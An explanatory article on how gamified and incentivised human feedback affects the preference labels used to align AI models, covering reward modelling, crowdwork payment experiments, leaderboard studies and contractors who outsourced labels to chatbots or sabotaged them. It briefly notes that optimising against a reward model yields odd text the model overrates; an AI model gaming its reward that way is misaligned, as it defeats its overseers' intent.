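# Does gamifying human feedback improve or corrupt the labels used to align AI models?

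## How human judgements become training data, and what it means to gamify them

Companies that build AI models such as ChatGPT and Claude train them partly on human judgements. People read two answers from a model and pick the better one, mark an output as harmful or harmless, or attack the model and report whether the attack worked. The purpose is alignment, or getting a model to behave as its developers and users intend. This takes many judgements, and making them is dull and costs money, so some organisers have tried gamification, which means adding game elements such as points, levels or leaderboards to work that is not a game. Some projects go further and collect judgements through an actual game, a public vote or a contest with prizes.

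People who want to win may do more work and pay closer attention to it, but they may also look for whatever earns points, even if that isn't an honest and careful judgement. Much of the research on this used image labelling and other simple tasks where somebody already knows the right answer, which is different from comparing two essays from a chatbot. How well the older findings apply to such comparisons depends partly on what happens to a judgement after someone submits it.

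### From a click to a trained model

An annotator is a person who judges or labels data, whether for pay, as a volunteer or as a player, and a label is one recorded judgement. Usually the annotator sees a prompt (what a user typed) and two answers from a model, A and B, and picks one. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* reproduces an early Anthropic screen where the annotator chats with the model and chooses between two replies. It also includes a screen from ordinary use of ChatGPT with two replies so close in content that the choice between them is almost certainly noisy.

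Developers collect and use human judgements in different ways. *Decoding Alignment* (Chalkidis, 2025), a survey of alignment documents from five companies, reports that about 40 contractors worked on InstructGPT, a 2022 forerunner of ChatGPT. They scored each answer from 1 to 7, then ranked between four and nine answers to the same prompt. Ranking is a quick way to collect comparisons, since a ranking of nine answers without ties yields 36 pairs. In 2022, Anthropic's annotators also recorded how strongly they preferred the chosen answer, but the company dropped the weakest preferences and counted the rest equally. Meta used four grades of preference strength to train its Llama 2 model. Usually, though, this detail is lost, and each row of preference data contains only a prompt, a chosen answer and a rejected answer.

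Lambert points out that the chosen answer only has to be better than the alternative shown, and both may be wrong. Which answer counts as better also depends on the instructions. Chalkidis notes that OpenAI told its InstructGPT annotators to prioritise helpfulness when they labelled training data, but truthfulness and harmlessness when they evaluated the finished model.

The developer then trains a second model, the reward model, to predict which output people would choose. It takes a prompt and an answer and returns a single number. The link between those numbers and the annotators' choices is a formula that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952:

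P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r_A − r_B)))

Here P(A beats B) is the probability that an annotator prefers answer A to answer B, r_A and r_B are the reward model's scores for the two answers, and exp means e (about 2.718) raised to the power in the brackets. The probability depends only on the gap between the scores. It is 0.5 when the scores are equal, 0.73 when A scores one point higher, and 0.88 when A scores two points higher.

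Training uses the formula to infer scores from the recorded choices. The scores start out close to arbitrary. For each row, the training program calculates the probability that the reward model assigned to the recorded choice, and the penalty is the negative logarithm of that probability. If the model scores A one point above B, the penalty is 0.31 when the annotator chose A and 1.31 when she chose B. In the second case, the program adjusts the model's internal settings so that answers like B score higher next time. After many thousands of rows, the scores roughly reflect what annotators tend to pick.

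In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a language model writes answers to many prompts, the reward model scores them, and a learning algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely. Developers add a penalty for moving too far from the starting model, because optimizing for the score without limit tends to produce odd text that the reward model overrates.

Direct preference optimisation (DPO), which Meta used for Llama 3 and Alibaba for Qwen 2, needs no separate reward model. It uses the same formula but calculates r_A from the model being trained. r_A is now a constant times the logarithm of the ratio between answer A's probability under this model and its probability under the starting model. Training on each comparison then raises the chosen answer's probability relative to the rejected one's.

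Either way, the training program receives only the annotator's choice, not the reason for it. An annotator who read both answers twice and one who clicked on the longer answer to keep up a winning streak leave identical rows in the file if they chose the same answer.

### What developers still buy from people

AI models now make many of the judgements that people made in 2022. In Constitutional AI, a method Anthropic introduced, a model produces or compares answers according to a written list of principles, and its output replaces human labels. Other comparisons need no judge because a program can check whether a mathematical answer is correct, or, in one of Lambert's examples, whether a poem about a goldfish starts every sentence with the letter g. Chalkidis quotes the phrase "most of our training data is model-generated" from Meta's documentation for Llama 3.

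People are still involved, however. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.8 (the safety and testing document that accompanies the model) lists three jobs for workers engaged through outside platforms, in a passage reproduced by the policy tracker ConductAtlas: preference selection, safety evaluation and adversarial testing. Anthropic's *Training Data Summary* (2026) for the later Claude Opus 5 includes "preference data used during reinforcement learning", which could cover human preferences, AI preferences or both. Lambert adds that people also write prompts and work on tasks at the edge of what models can do.

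About 50,000 people had access to Anthropic's human feedback platforms between May 2025 and April 2026 and generated some 133 million exchanges, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026), an article on one of the company's risk reports. The figure gives a sense of the size of the workforce but not of the amount of preference data, because most of these people could hold open-ended conversations and did not simply rate fixed answers. Preference data is also expensive. Lambert puts a smaller contract at around $500,000, with weekly deliveries over perhaps six weeks, and expects buyers to throw out a good part of the early batches.

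Lambert says the division of labour between people and machines in the newest models is not publicly known. As of 2026, he adds, no open model has come with fully open human preference data and the methods behind it. Chalkidis found detailed accounts of annotators only in early documents, mostly from 2022 and 2023. Of the six model families in Chalkidis's survey, only Anthropic's Claude came with published preference data, about 160,000 comparisons from 2022.

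Developers also score low on disclosure. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) graded 13 developers on 100 yes-or-no indicators. The average score was about 41 out of 100, and 31% on the twelve indicators about how developers acquire data. IBM met all twelve, while OpenAI met one, by naming its web crawler and explaining how sites can opt out of it. Stanford CRFM's *OpenAI Transparency Report*, which covers the o3 model for the same index, lists the sources of human-made data, the instructions to annotators, and annotators' pay, location and protections as "Not disclosed".

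Even a developer with a full score here may not have disclosed whether its annotation work is gamified. To earn the point on labour practices, it has to give the rate of pay, the main countries and the protections in place, or disclose that it does not know. It does not have to say whether annotators get a bonus for agreeing with one another, lose work after failing a hidden test, or see their names on a leaderboard. So nobody outside the companies can say how much of today's alignment data comes from gamified work.

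### What each scheme pays for

Paid crowdwork is the usual alternative to a game. A platform splits a large job into small tasks and pays people to do them online, often at a fixed price per task. A game with a purpose is one whose ordinary play produces useful data. For example, two strangers look at the same picture and score when they type the same word, which then becomes a label for the picture. The players come for the fun and may not be paid.

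Two other forms reward attacks on models. A red-teaming contest is a timed competition to make a model misbehave, with ranks or prizes for the most successful attackers. A bug bounty, an idea from software security, is a standing offer to pay for each valid report of a flaw. Anthropic runs private bounties through HackerOne, a company that manages such programmes, and some cover weaknesses in Anthropic's models.

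The reward rule is a better guide to the resulting data than these names are. Two games with the same cartoon graphics may reward opposite behaviour, and a game may reward the same behaviour as a paid job.

| What earns the reward | Where it is common | The cheapest way to earn it |
|---|---|---|
| Volume | Pay per task, points per label | Answer fast and read little |
| Agreement | Games that pair players | Give the answer that others will give |
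| Matching a known answer | Crowdwork with hidden test questions | Recognise the tests and take care only there |
| Winning votes | Question-and-answer sites, public contests | Please the voters |
| Breaking a model | Red-teaming contests, bug bounties | Reuse an attack that already works |

The last column describes a temptation. Experiments can measure how many people give in to it, and the number varies a lot with the stakes and with how closely anyone checks.

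Rules like these also apply to work that nobody calls a game. In 2022 Anthropic selected annotators on the crowdwork site Mechanical Turk partly by how much work they did, which gave those who wanted to keep the job a reason to be fast. Chalkidis reports that it did not filter them by agreement or any other direct measure of label quality. OpenAI screened its InstructGPT contractors largely by how well their answers matched those of its own researchers, so they had a reason to answer as its researchers would. Anthropic also first trained its reward models on comparisons from StackExchange, Reddit and Wikipedia, using the communities' up-votes in place of annotators' preferences.

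### Four measures of label quality

Whether gamification improves or corrupts the labels depends on how their quality is measured. The simplest measure is accuracy on questions with known answers, which the organiser mixes in with the rest without telling the annotator which they are. This works better for labelling pictures of dogs than for preference data, because many comparisons, such as which of two condolence letters is kinder, have no answer key. Organisers can test only the comparisons that a fact or a calculation settles.

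Agreement between annotators is a popular measure largely because it needs no answer key. Two people who choose between A and B by tossing coins will still agree half the time, so researchers often report how far agreement exceeds chance. Agreement above chance shows that annotators are judging in similar ways, but they may be making the same mistake.

New information per label is how much a label adds to what the organiser already has. The thousandth "dog" label on a picture of a dog adds almost nothing, however accurate it is. The label "Dalmatian" adds something, and so does a correct label on a comparison that divides annotators evenly.

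Coverage is the range of cases in the data and of people who label them. The InstructGPT annotators were mostly under 35, and 53% of them lived in Southeast Asia. Anthropic's 2022 annotators all lived in the United States. Either group might label accurately and agree with one another, yet still miss what offends or helps people elsewhere.

A reward can raise one of these measures and lower another. In an invented example, answer A is long and fluent but contains an arithmetic error, while answer B is short and correct. Seven in ten annotators miss the error and prefer A. The rest check the sum and prefer B. If everyone labels honestly, accuracy is 30%, and two annotators drawn at random agree 58% of the time (0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3).

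Now the organiser pays a bonus for matching a random partner. The three careful annotators can guess that most people will wrongly choose A. Answering B honestly would win them the bonus about 30% of the time, and answering A about 70%, so they switch to A. Agreement rises to 100% and accuracy falls to zero, but a dashboard that tracked only agreement would show a large improvement.

The switch also makes the reward model worse, even though the majority was wrong from the start. With honest labels, the Bradley–Terry formula fits a seven-to-three split with a gap of about 0.85 points in favour of A, a mild preference. After the switch, every label favours A, so the data no longer contains any sign that something was wrong with it. No finite gap gives a probability of exactly 1, so training on these labels keeps pushing the two scores apart.

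It therefore matters whether a scheme produces random or systematic errors. Random errors, such as those of a tired annotator who clicks anywhere, favour no particular kind of answer. They largely cancel out if enough extra labels are collected. Systematic errors favour the same kind of answer, and collecting more labels only makes that bias look better established. Lambert lists several biases that preference data has even without gamification, towards longer answers, certain formatting, flattery and answers that open well. A reward rule applies to every annotator, so if it distorts their choices, it is likely to push many of them in the same direction.

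## What annotators do when they are paid by the task

Labels from ordinary paid work have many flaws. Annotators may be bored or in a hurry, and some cheat. The fair comparison is therefore between gamified labels and those the same money would normally buy from a contractor.

A fixed payment for each finished task, which economists call a piece rate, can work very well. In *Volunteering vs. Work for Pay* (2013), Mao, Kamar and colleagues cite Safelite, a company that fits car windscreens, which became 44% more productive when it switched from hourly wages to payment per job. Its workers earned more too. But Safelite also had a policy that discouraged sloppy work, which is easy to notice when a windscreen leaks. Sloppy annotation is harder to notice because a careless click on answer A looks the same as a careful one.

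Suppose that comparing two chatbot answers pays 50 cents (these numbers are invented). An annotator who reads both answers properly needs three minutes and earns $10 an hour. One who skims needs one minute and earns $30. Careful reading pays better only if the organiser refuses to pay for more than two in three of the skimmed labels. That is hard to do when a question has only two possible answers, because a skimmer who chooses blindly will be right about half the time. Even an organiser who knew every correct answer and refused to pay for every wrong one would pay this skimmer about $15 an hour.

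When a client rejects a task on Mechanical Turk, the worker loses the fee and their approval rating falls. Ho, Suri and colleagues (2015), in *Incentivizing High Quality Crowdwork*, explain that this rating is the share of a worker's submitted tasks that clients have accepted. Clients treat it as a reputation, and a low one can shut a worker out of later jobs. This gives workers a reason to take some care, or at least to avoid looking careless.

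Annotators face different temptations depending on what they are paid for. Mao and colleagues gave Mechanical Turk workers a task from Planet Hunters, a project in which volunteers search for planets around other stars. The workers looked at graphs of a star's brightness and drew a box around any dip that might be a planet passing in front of it. Of the 1,000 graphs, 250 contained artificial dips, so the researchers could check the answers. They paid some workers per graph, some for their time and some per box, regardless of accuracy.

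The researchers added a safeguard to each payment rule. Workers paid per graph could click straight through, so they had to spend at least five seconds on each one. Workers paid per box could draw boxes everywhere, so the researchers allowed no more than eight per graph. Workers paid for their time could leave the task and still earn money, so the session ended after three minutes of inactivity. Even with these safeguards, and at roughly equal cost, the three rules led to significant differences in the quality of the work and the time people spent on it.

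With the right payment rule, the paid workers were about as accurate as the volunteers, and perhaps faster. They were also less driven by money than the arithmetic above suggests. Many said they stopped because they were worried about the quality of their work, although some may have been worried about their approval ratings.

### What more money buys

In a 2009 experiment summarised by Mao and colleagues, Winter Mason and Duncan Watts tested whether better pay reduces careless work. They offered different amounts per task and let people do as many tasks as they liked. The Penn Gazette, reporting a talk by Watts, describes one task, which was to put shuffled traffic-camera pictures back in order. The camera had taken the pictures two seconds apart, so ordering them was difficult when traffic was slow.

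People who earned more per task did more tasks, but they were no more accurate. According to the Gazette, the extra money led people who were already doing badly to hand in even more mediocre work. Mason and Watts's explanation was that the better-paid workers also thought the work was worth more, so they felt no more generously treated than anyone else and had no extra motivation. The payment method mattered more than the amount. People paid only after finishing a whole batch of tasks put in more effort than people paid a little for each one.

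In 2011 Aaron Shaw, John Horton and Daniel Chen compared 14 financial and social incentives on Mechanical Turk, and most made little difference to quality. Mao and colleagues report that two schemes produced better work, and that both made a worker's pay depend on other workers' answers. Ho and colleagues add that one of these punished people for disagreeing with the others. Punishing people for objectively wrong answers had no significant effect. This suggests that annotators respond to a comparison with their peers, but it doesn't justify fining people for dissent, since the majority may be wrong.

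Shaw's bonuses, 3 cents on top of a 30-cent fee, may have been too small. Ho and colleagues tested when a bonus for good work helps. Their experiments are the most useful of this group because they varied the size of the bonus, the standard for earning it and the task.

In the first experiment, 1,000 workers proofread articles of 500 to 700 words, each with 20 planted typos, for 50 cents. Some could earn another dollar if they found at least 75% of the typos that other workers found. These workers found an average of 1.3 more typos than workers with no bonus. Paying workers the extra dollar regardless of how many typos they found improved the work by the same amount, which seems to contradict Mason and Watts. It cost $1.50 per worker, compared with 97 cents for the conditional bonus.

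Another group of workers helps explain the contradiction. The researchers promised them their 50 cents if they found just one typo, and there was always one in the first few lines. When no bonus was offered, these workers found 1.5 fewer typos than workers without that promise. Apparently people on Mechanical Turk normally assume that a client may reject poor work, so they treat even a flat fee as something they could lose, and a larger fee gives them more to lose. Ho and colleagues suggest that extra pay had less room to improve the work in earlier studies because the task was easy or the instructions had already made clear what was acceptable.

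They put this into a formula. A worker chooses the quality of work, q, that makes this quantity as large as possible:

U(q) = p × Pr(base | q) + b × Pr(bonus | q) − c(q)

Here p is the basic fee and b is the bonus. The two Pr terms are the worker's guesses at the chance of receiving each payment for work of quality q, and c(q) is the cost of the worker's effort in money terms. The guesses matter more than the real chances, because workers often don't know what standard the client will apply.

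Suppose careful reading raises a worker's chance of a bonus from 30% to 60%, and the worker would want at least 20 cents for the extra effort. By the formula, a $1 bonus adds 30 cents to the worker's expected pay, so the worker reads carefully. A 5-cent bonus adds only 1.5 cents, too little to justify the effort. Shaw's 3-cent bonus could have justified at most 3 cents' worth of extra effort, even if careful reading had raised the chance of a bonus from 0% to 100%.

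The experiments fit this fairly well. A 5-cent bonus did not noticeably improve proofreading. Across the amounts Ho and colleagues tried, workers found 1.4 more typos for each extra dollar of bonus, though the gains shrank as the bonus grew. It made little difference whether the standard for earning the bonus was fairly low or fairly high, but requiring workers to find 100% of the typos that others had found brought no significant improvement, perhaps because some people gave up.

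Workers given a target of "at least 5 typos" found 1.9 fewer typos than workers given a target of 25% of what other workers found, although the two targets are almost the same when an article contains 20. They did not stop reading earlier, so they weren't simply leaving after the fifth typo. The workers with the percentage target may have overestimated how many typos they needed to find. An organiser who announces an exact and easy standard could end up with work that only just meets it.

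The researchers then tried the bonus on three more tasks. They also checked whether workers without a bonus did better when they spent longer on a task.

| Task | Did more time go with better work? | Effect of a $1 bonus for good work |
|---|---|---|
| Proofreading | Yes: 0.42 more typos per minute | 1.3 more typos found |
| Deciding whether 20 pairs of images were identical | Yes: 0.17 more correct answers per minute | Better than a flat fee of the same total size |
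| Transcribing handwriting | No | No significant effect |
| Transcribing speech with heavy accents | No | No significant effect |

Handwriting left little room for improvement, since workers without a bonus already got 95.2% of the words right. The speech task left more, with accuracy at 75.4%, but a bonus doesn't help people make out a word through a strong accent. Ho and colleagues call tasks like the first two effort-responsive, meaning that trying harder leads to better work. They advise clients to run a small trial with a flat fee and see whether the slower workers do better. If they don't, a bonus is probably a waste of money. *How different types of participant payments alter task performance*, an experiment on paying research participants, similarly found that incentives made the most difference on moderately difficult tasks and less on very easy and very hard ones.

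Preference data contains both kinds of task. An annotator who works through the arithmetic in two answers may discover that the more fluent one is wrong, and a bonus could pay for that effort. If the answers differ only slightly in tone, another ten minutes of reading probably won't change the choice. Deciding who has earned the bonus is also a problem. Ho and colleagues could count typos because they had planted them. An organiser who doesn't know which of two essays is better must rely on a reviewer's opinion or on agreement with other annotators, and people who want the money will then try to predict what the reviewer or the other annotators will choose.

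### Chatbots, random picks and sabotage

These experiments date from a time when workers who wanted to save effort had to skim or guess. Now the people who judge ChatGPT's answers can also ask ChatGPT or a competing chatbot to do the judging for them.

Cox (2026) describes the work of hundreds of contractors on one OpenAI project in *Inside 'Project Lily'*, an investigation for the technology news site 404 Media. The contractors read a real user's prompt, summarise what they think the user wants, then rate and critique a set of answers. Internal instructions list helpfulness, accuracy and a suitably warm style as qualities to look for. A chatbot can produce a plausible version of this work in seconds, faster than a person can do it.

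Eight days later, in *People Training OpenAI's AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI* (2026), Cox reported that companies supplying contractors to OpenAI had dismissed several of them for using AI to do their work. One contractor described seeing AI use "all the time" and said that "in a group of thousands there are tons that have been caught." Another admitted to it, telling Cox, "I just needed a little boost," and shared what appeared to be a termination letter that mentioned problems with the "authenticity" of the work.

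Two of the contractors who spoke to Cox worked for Mercor, which hires experts to produce and judge training data. The company replied that its contracts strictly prohibit using language models to complete projects, that it invests heavily in detecting misuse, and that it removes people immediately after confirming a case. Its clients are paying for human judgement, and they could get a chatbot's opinion far more cheaply without a contractor.

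A chatbot's label may well be more accurate than one from an annotator who has stopped reading. But when many annotators use the same chatbot, any bias it has, such as towards long answers or a certain style of formatting, will appear in all their labels as a systematic error. These annotators will agree closely with one another, so an organiser who measures quality by agreement may take them for the best on the project.

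Catching annotators who use chatbots depends largely on other people's suspicions. According to documents that Cox obtained, the contractors who review the work are not allowed to use AI-detection software, because it is unreliable. They look for signs such as repeated words and AI-style punctuation, and are supposed to judge the overall pattern. They keep their reasons to themselves so that suspected workers don't learn what to hide. Finishing very quickly is another warning sign, but a weak one on its own, because honest workers can also be quick and someone using a chatbot can wait before submitting.

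These accounts show that the practice exists and that at least some employers act on it, but they are little evidence of how common it is. "Tons" is vague, and even a full list of dismissals would leave out everyone who wasn't caught.

Cox also spoke to a contractor who had worked on models for various AI companies and had given up on the job in a different way. This person gave "zero attention to the results" and either chose at random or deliberately picked the worst output, sometimes to sabotage the training. This is again one anonymous person's account, but the two behaviours it describes have rather different effects.

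In a hypothetical example, honest annotators choose the better of two answers 80% of the time. If one annotator in ten starts choosing at random, the better answer's share of the labels falls to 77%. If those annotators instead try to choose the worse answer, and succeed 80% of the time, the share falls to 74%. Sabotage lowers the share twice as far as random choice does, but it takes more work because the saboteur has to read the answers.

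The contractor doubted that it made much difference, because hundreds of other people were also rating prompts. That is reasonable if several people judge each comparison and the developer combines their votes, but if only one person judges it, nobody can outvote a saboteur.

### The clock and the tracker

Contractors can face pressure to rush even when they are paid by the hour, as many who do this work for AI companies now are. Josh Dzieza interviewed more than 30 people in the trade for *You Could Be Next*, a March 2026 feature in The Verge and New York Magazine. 凤凰网 published a Chinese translation, *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己*, in October 2026. Almost everyone he interviewed said that as a project went on, the demands grew while the time allowed and the pay shrank. Managers replaced people who couldn't keep up.

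A time allowance can turn an hourly wage back into a piece rate. One retail expert who spoke to Dzieza was employed to write requests that a model would fail at. Her allowance per task fell from eight hours to five, and then to three and a half. At a hypothetical $40 an hour, her maximum pay per task would have fallen from $320 to $140. If she then took five hours to do a task properly but charged for three and a half, she would earn $28 an hour, and taking more time would lower that rate further.

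Chris, a television writer working for Mercor, did much the same to protect his place on a project. (Dzieza changed most of his interviewees' names.) A program called Insightful timed him to the second and monitored what he did on his computer. He could lose pay for time the software classed as unproductive, and if he didn't type for a few minutes, a message appeared asking whether he had been working. Chris switched the software off while he read the instructions, so that he would look faster. When he ran over the time allowed, he stopped the timer and finished the job without pay.

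The companies told Dzieza that they need such software to record hours accurately and to prevent cheating, by which they mean using AI. Cox's findings make that a fair concern. But the retail expert responded to her shrinking allowance by turning Insightful off and opening ChatGPT and Microsoft's Copilot. She asked them how to change her request so that they would fail at it. Then she asked another chatbot whether the result sounded AI-written and, if so, to make it sound more human. In her case, at least, the pressure to be quick led to the AI use that the tracking was meant to prevent.

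Unpaid work off the timer also corrupts the organiser's records. If enough people do what Chris did, the average logged time will be three and a half hours per task when the real average is five. A manager who sees this will think the allowance is generous and may cut it again.

Some tasks also arrive at odd hours. Almost Social's *The Laid-off Scientists and Lawyers Training AI to Steal Their Careers* (2026) quotes an exchange from Dzieza's article in which workers responded to a 7 p.m. announcement of new tasks. One asked how long the tasks would last, and another wanted to know "whether I can sleep or not." Nobody answered, so the workers traded tips for staying awake. A worker too tired to check facts may judge responses by length and polish, which produces systematic errors as well as random ones.

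A larger set of complaints comes from *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, a report by the Communications Workers of America's Alphabet workers' branch and the campaign group TechEquity. They surveyed 160 data workers in the United States and interviewed 15. More than half of those with a time allowance felt it was often too short to do the task accurately, and 87% said they regularly received tasks for which they had inadequate training. Median pay was $15 an hour, and two-thirds spent at least three hours a week waiting at their computers for work, usually without pay. The union has an interest in such findings, and workers' opinions about their deadlines are no substitute for a measurement of their errors, but workers are better placed than most to judge whether they had time to read the text.

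Short contracts add to the pressure. In an essay excerpted by Longreads, the screenwriter Ruth Fowler says that companies hired and fired her on seven projects across four platforms between February and April 2026. Mercor responded that it tries to give workers "as much notice as possible when these projects change". Someone who expects to be gone in two weeks has little reason to build a reputation for careful judgement, which is one of the few things that keeps a piece-rate worker from rushing.

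Workers must also satisfy whatever the tracking software measures. Dzieza, in a passage that Longreads quotes, writes of each platform's "unique and mysterious recipe of productivity metrics". Brad Salomons describes one such metric in *digital boss* (Salomons, 2026), a post on his personal blog about working for an AI-training company that he doesn't name. He mostly matched images and wrote long descriptions of them. He didn't object to software recording his hours, since he accepted that people would cheat if they reported their own. But the same software also gave him a productivity score that seemed to depend on mouse movement, and he risked restricted access to work if it fell below 65%.

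So he moved his mouse slowly around the desk while he read, and when he typed, he moved it a little after each sentence. He also stopped accepting tasks that involved reading or watching videos, because his score would drop however well he did them. This is one person's account of one employer, but the rule gives annotators who want to keep their jobs a clear incentive to avoid tasks that are mostly reading, such as comparing two long chatbot answers.

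## How points, levels and leaderboards change the amount and accuracy of labels

Organisers who gamify annotation usually start with points, levels or a leaderboard. Annotators earn points for the work they do, reach levels at certain point totals, and see how they rank against one another on a leaderboard. All three are easy to add to an existing task and, unlike a cash bonus, cost the organiser nothing per label.

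Several studies have tested the effect of points, levels and leaderboards on labels by running the same task with and without them, mostly with pictures. People usually do more work when they can earn points, although the increase may fade or come from only a few participants. The effect on accuracy is much less consistent.

### Tagging paintings for points

In *Towards understanding the effects of individual gamification elements on intrinsic motivation*, Mekler, Brühlmann and colleagues (2017) asked 273 people to tag 15 abstract paintings. Participants saw each painting for five seconds, then typed as many words as they liked to describe the emotions in it. They came from a university's list of volunteers and could win one of five $50 gift coupons.

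The researchers randomly gave each person one of four versions. The plain version contained only the task. In the points version, every tag earned 100 points. The leaderboard version also listed four rivals with 1,000, 3,000, 6,000 and 10,000 points. The researchers invented these rivals so that everyone had the same chance of climbing. In the levels version, players instead reached a new level at each of those four scores.

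Two evaluators then rated how well each tag fitted the painting's emotional content, from 1 (not at all) to 3 (well).

| Version | Tags per person | Average quality, 1 to 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | 54 | 1.44 |
| Points | 64 | 1.39 |
| Points and levels | 73 | 1.44 |
| Points and leaderboard | 76 | 1.42 |

Points alone raised the number of tags by about a fifth, and levels or a leaderboard raised it by more than a third. Levels worked about as well as the leaderboard, so having a target may have mattered more than competing. The small differences in tag quality could easily be due to chance.

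The quality of the tags was poor to begin with. An average of 1.4 is possible only if most of the ratings were 1, so quality had little room to fall. The game also awarded points only for the number of tags, so a player who typed "sad" under all 15 paintings would have earned as many points as one who thought about each of them.

People who typed more tags also tended to type worse ones (a correlation of −0.38, where 0 means no relationship and −1 a perfect inverse one). The pattern was much the same in the plain version, so the points didn't create it, but they may have led people to type more tags of lower quality. The spread of the data suggests that 20 extra tags went with a quality score about 0.06 lower. With only about 70 people per version, a drop of that size could easily have gone undetected.

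The correlation may arise because the first word that comes to mind for a painting fits better than the eighth, rather than because prolific people were careless. In that case, an organiser could keep everyone's first few tags and throw away the rest. This wouldn't work for preference data, where an annotator gives only one answer per comparison.

### What rewards may do to motivation

Mekler and colleagues also asked whether points change how people feel about the work. Psychologists call motivation intrinsic when people do something because they find it interesting or enjoyable, and extrinsic when they do it for a separate result, such as money or praise. An old worry is that extrinsic motivation can crowd out intrinsic motivation, an effect known as overjustification. An annotator who used to enjoy judging answers may come to see it as something she does for points, and lose interest if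 the points stop.

Self-determination theory, developed by psychologists Edward Deci and Richard Ryan, is one account of when this happens. It holds that people need to feel competent and that they are acting by choice. A score that shows someone she is doing well can increase her intrinsic motivation by making her feel competent, but the same score can reduce it if she experiences it as a way of controlling her. In a 1999 review, Deci, Ryan and Richard Koestner found that some rewards, though far from all, reduce intrinsic motivation.

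The type of motivation could affect both the number and the quality of labels. Mekler and colleagues cite a 2014 review of 40 years of research, by Christopher Cerasoli and others, in which incentives strongly predicted how much people did. Intrinsic motivation predicted quantity only moderately, but was associated with greater and better effort. If this holds for annotation, points should increase the number of labels without improving their quality, and might lower it if they reduce annotators' interest in the task.

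The painting experiment fits the first part of that prediction but doesn't support the second, because the game elements didn't reduce intrinsic motivation. The average score on a seven-point questionnaire was 4.8 in the plain version and between 4.5 and 4.8 in the others, a difference that chance could easily explain. Supporters of gamification had hoped that players would feel more competent, but they didn't.

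Mekler's study put little pressure on players, however. The instructions avoided words such as "must" and "should", nobody lost anything by scoring badly, and the whole study took about 22 minutes. The score also didn't reflect the quality of the tags, so players had little reason to feel competent. The researchers never removed the points to see whether people would continue without them. Hanus and Fox studied gamification in a classroom over a longer period and did find lower intrinsic motivation. Contractors who lose work when their scores drop are probably more like those students than like Mekler's volunteers.

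*Reward Systems in Human Computation Games* (Siu and Riedl, 2016) gives some support to the part of the theory about choice. Players matched ingredients to recipes and earned game currency for the tasks they completed successfully. Some could choose whether to spend it on a leaderboard position, clothes for a cartoon chef or short stories, while the rest received one of these rewards at random. The players with a choice worked faster and more accurately, but they may just have liked their rewards better. Since every player got rewards, the experiment also can't show whether either version works better than offering none.

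### Six months of labelling at IBM

Lee, Dugan and colleagues (2013), in *Experiments on Motivational Feedback for Crowdsourced Workers*, ran a much longer experiment inside IBM. A company website collected tweets by IBM staff, which required identifying their Twitter accounts. The site showed each visitor an account and asked them to find its owner in the staff directory. Visitors could also mark the account as belonging to a former employee, an IBM group such as an office or product, or someone unconnected with the company.

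IBM didn't pay for this work. Between August 2012 and February 2013, 437 people completed at least one task and labelled 4,154 accounts between them. The researchers then checked every label and counted as wrong the 5% they couldn't settle.

The site randomly assigned each user one of seven displays. One gave no feedback. Three gave plain feedback: a personal tally of accounts identified, a tally for the whole site, or both. The last three added game elements to those tallies, with levels for the personal one and a leaderboard for the site-wide one.

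| Display | People who did any work | Labels per person | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| No feedback | 66 | 6.0 | 75% |
| Personal tally | 69 | 4.5 | 64% |
| Site tally | 57 | 2.4 | 32% |
| Both tallies | 53 | 4.7 | 59% |
| Personal tally with levels | 61 | 11.6 | 89% |
| Site tally with leaderboard | 71 | 20.7 | 86% |
| Both tallies, levels and leaderboard | 61 | 14.5 | 60% |

Lee and colleagues had expected game elements to lower accuracy by encouraging people to cheat. Instead, overall accuracy was 79% with the three gamified displays and 56% with the three that gave plain feedback. For an organiser considering adding levels to a task without feedback, the more relevant comparison is with the people who got no feedback. They were 75% accurate, so the gain was four percentage points.

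The 89% accuracy with levels is still surprising, because the tallies counted every account that a person identified, correctly or not. Perhaps the work was too easy for cheating to save much effort. The researchers say that people could often find the owner quickly from scattered clues, and that many employees used the same photo on Twitter and in the directory. The site also emailed every employee whom somebody matched to an account, so a careless answer could bother a colleague. Anonymous annotators who compare chatbot answers don't have that reason to be careful.

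People who got both levels and a leaderboard were only 60% accurate. Lee and colleagues suspect that too much gamification leads people to play for the rewards and ignore the work. One person who had cheated told them she had paid no attention to the task. Their explanation is plausible, but the evidence is thin because only 61 people worked with that display, and a few careless people who produced many labels could have lowered the overall accuracy.

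Levels and leaderboards also affected participation over different periods. People shown only levels did the most work on their first day, but most of them then stopped. The two groups with a leaderboard kept contributing. In the group with both features, more people were still visiting after a month than returned after one day in any group without a leaderboard. However, the group with both features was the least accurate of the three gamified groups.

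### A few people do most of the work

IBM averaged accuracy over labels rather than people, so someone who labelled 300 accounts counts 300 times as much as someone who labelled one. Accuracy was 84% among people who gave more than ten labels, 39% among the rest, and 75% overall. If the two group figures are also averages over labels, the busier group must have supplied about four-fifths of the data.

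One very active person can distort a comparison of two groups' accuracy when all their labels are pooled. In an invented example, two groups of 60 people do the same task. In each group, 59 people give five labels each and are right 40% of the time. The 60th person in the first group gives 500 labels, 95% of them correct, while the 60th in the second group performs like everyone else. The first group's accuracy is 75% and the second's is 40%, although the other 59 people in each group performed the same.

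A leaderboard might create such enthusiasts, since some people will work very hard to be first, but random assignment might also have put one in the leaderboard group by chance. Lee and colleagues found a few exceptionally busy people in that group and in three others, including the one with no feedback. Each display had 50 to 70 active people, so it's hard to tell how much of the difference in accuracy was due to the display.

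Their result on the amount of work is more trustworthy. They used a rank-based test, which stops one enthusiast from dominating the result, and the game elements still led to significantly more labels. The same kind of test gives much less support to their conclusion that no feedback is better than plain feedback, because the difference in the number of labels between those groups could well be due to chance.

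Online participation is usually lopsided. Lee and colleagues cite a rule of thumb from the web-design consultant Jakob Nielsen that 90% of users contribute nothing, 9% contribute a little, and 1% contribute almost everything. Participation was less lopsided on IBM's site, where 14% of the people who signed up did at least one task.

This matters more for preference data than for Twitter accounts, because the correct owner of an account doesn't depend on who labels it. Suppose one person supplies 500 comparisons between a long answer and a short one, and 99 others supply five each. She picks the long answer 80% of the time, and the others have no preference about length. In the combined data, the long answer wins 65% of the time. A reward model trained on these labels will learn to favour long answers, even though only one of the 100 annotators prefers them.

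The organiser can limit how many labels each person gives, or give less weight to labels from prolific people. Either would reduce the bias, but would also lose much of the extra volume that made the leaderboard attractive.

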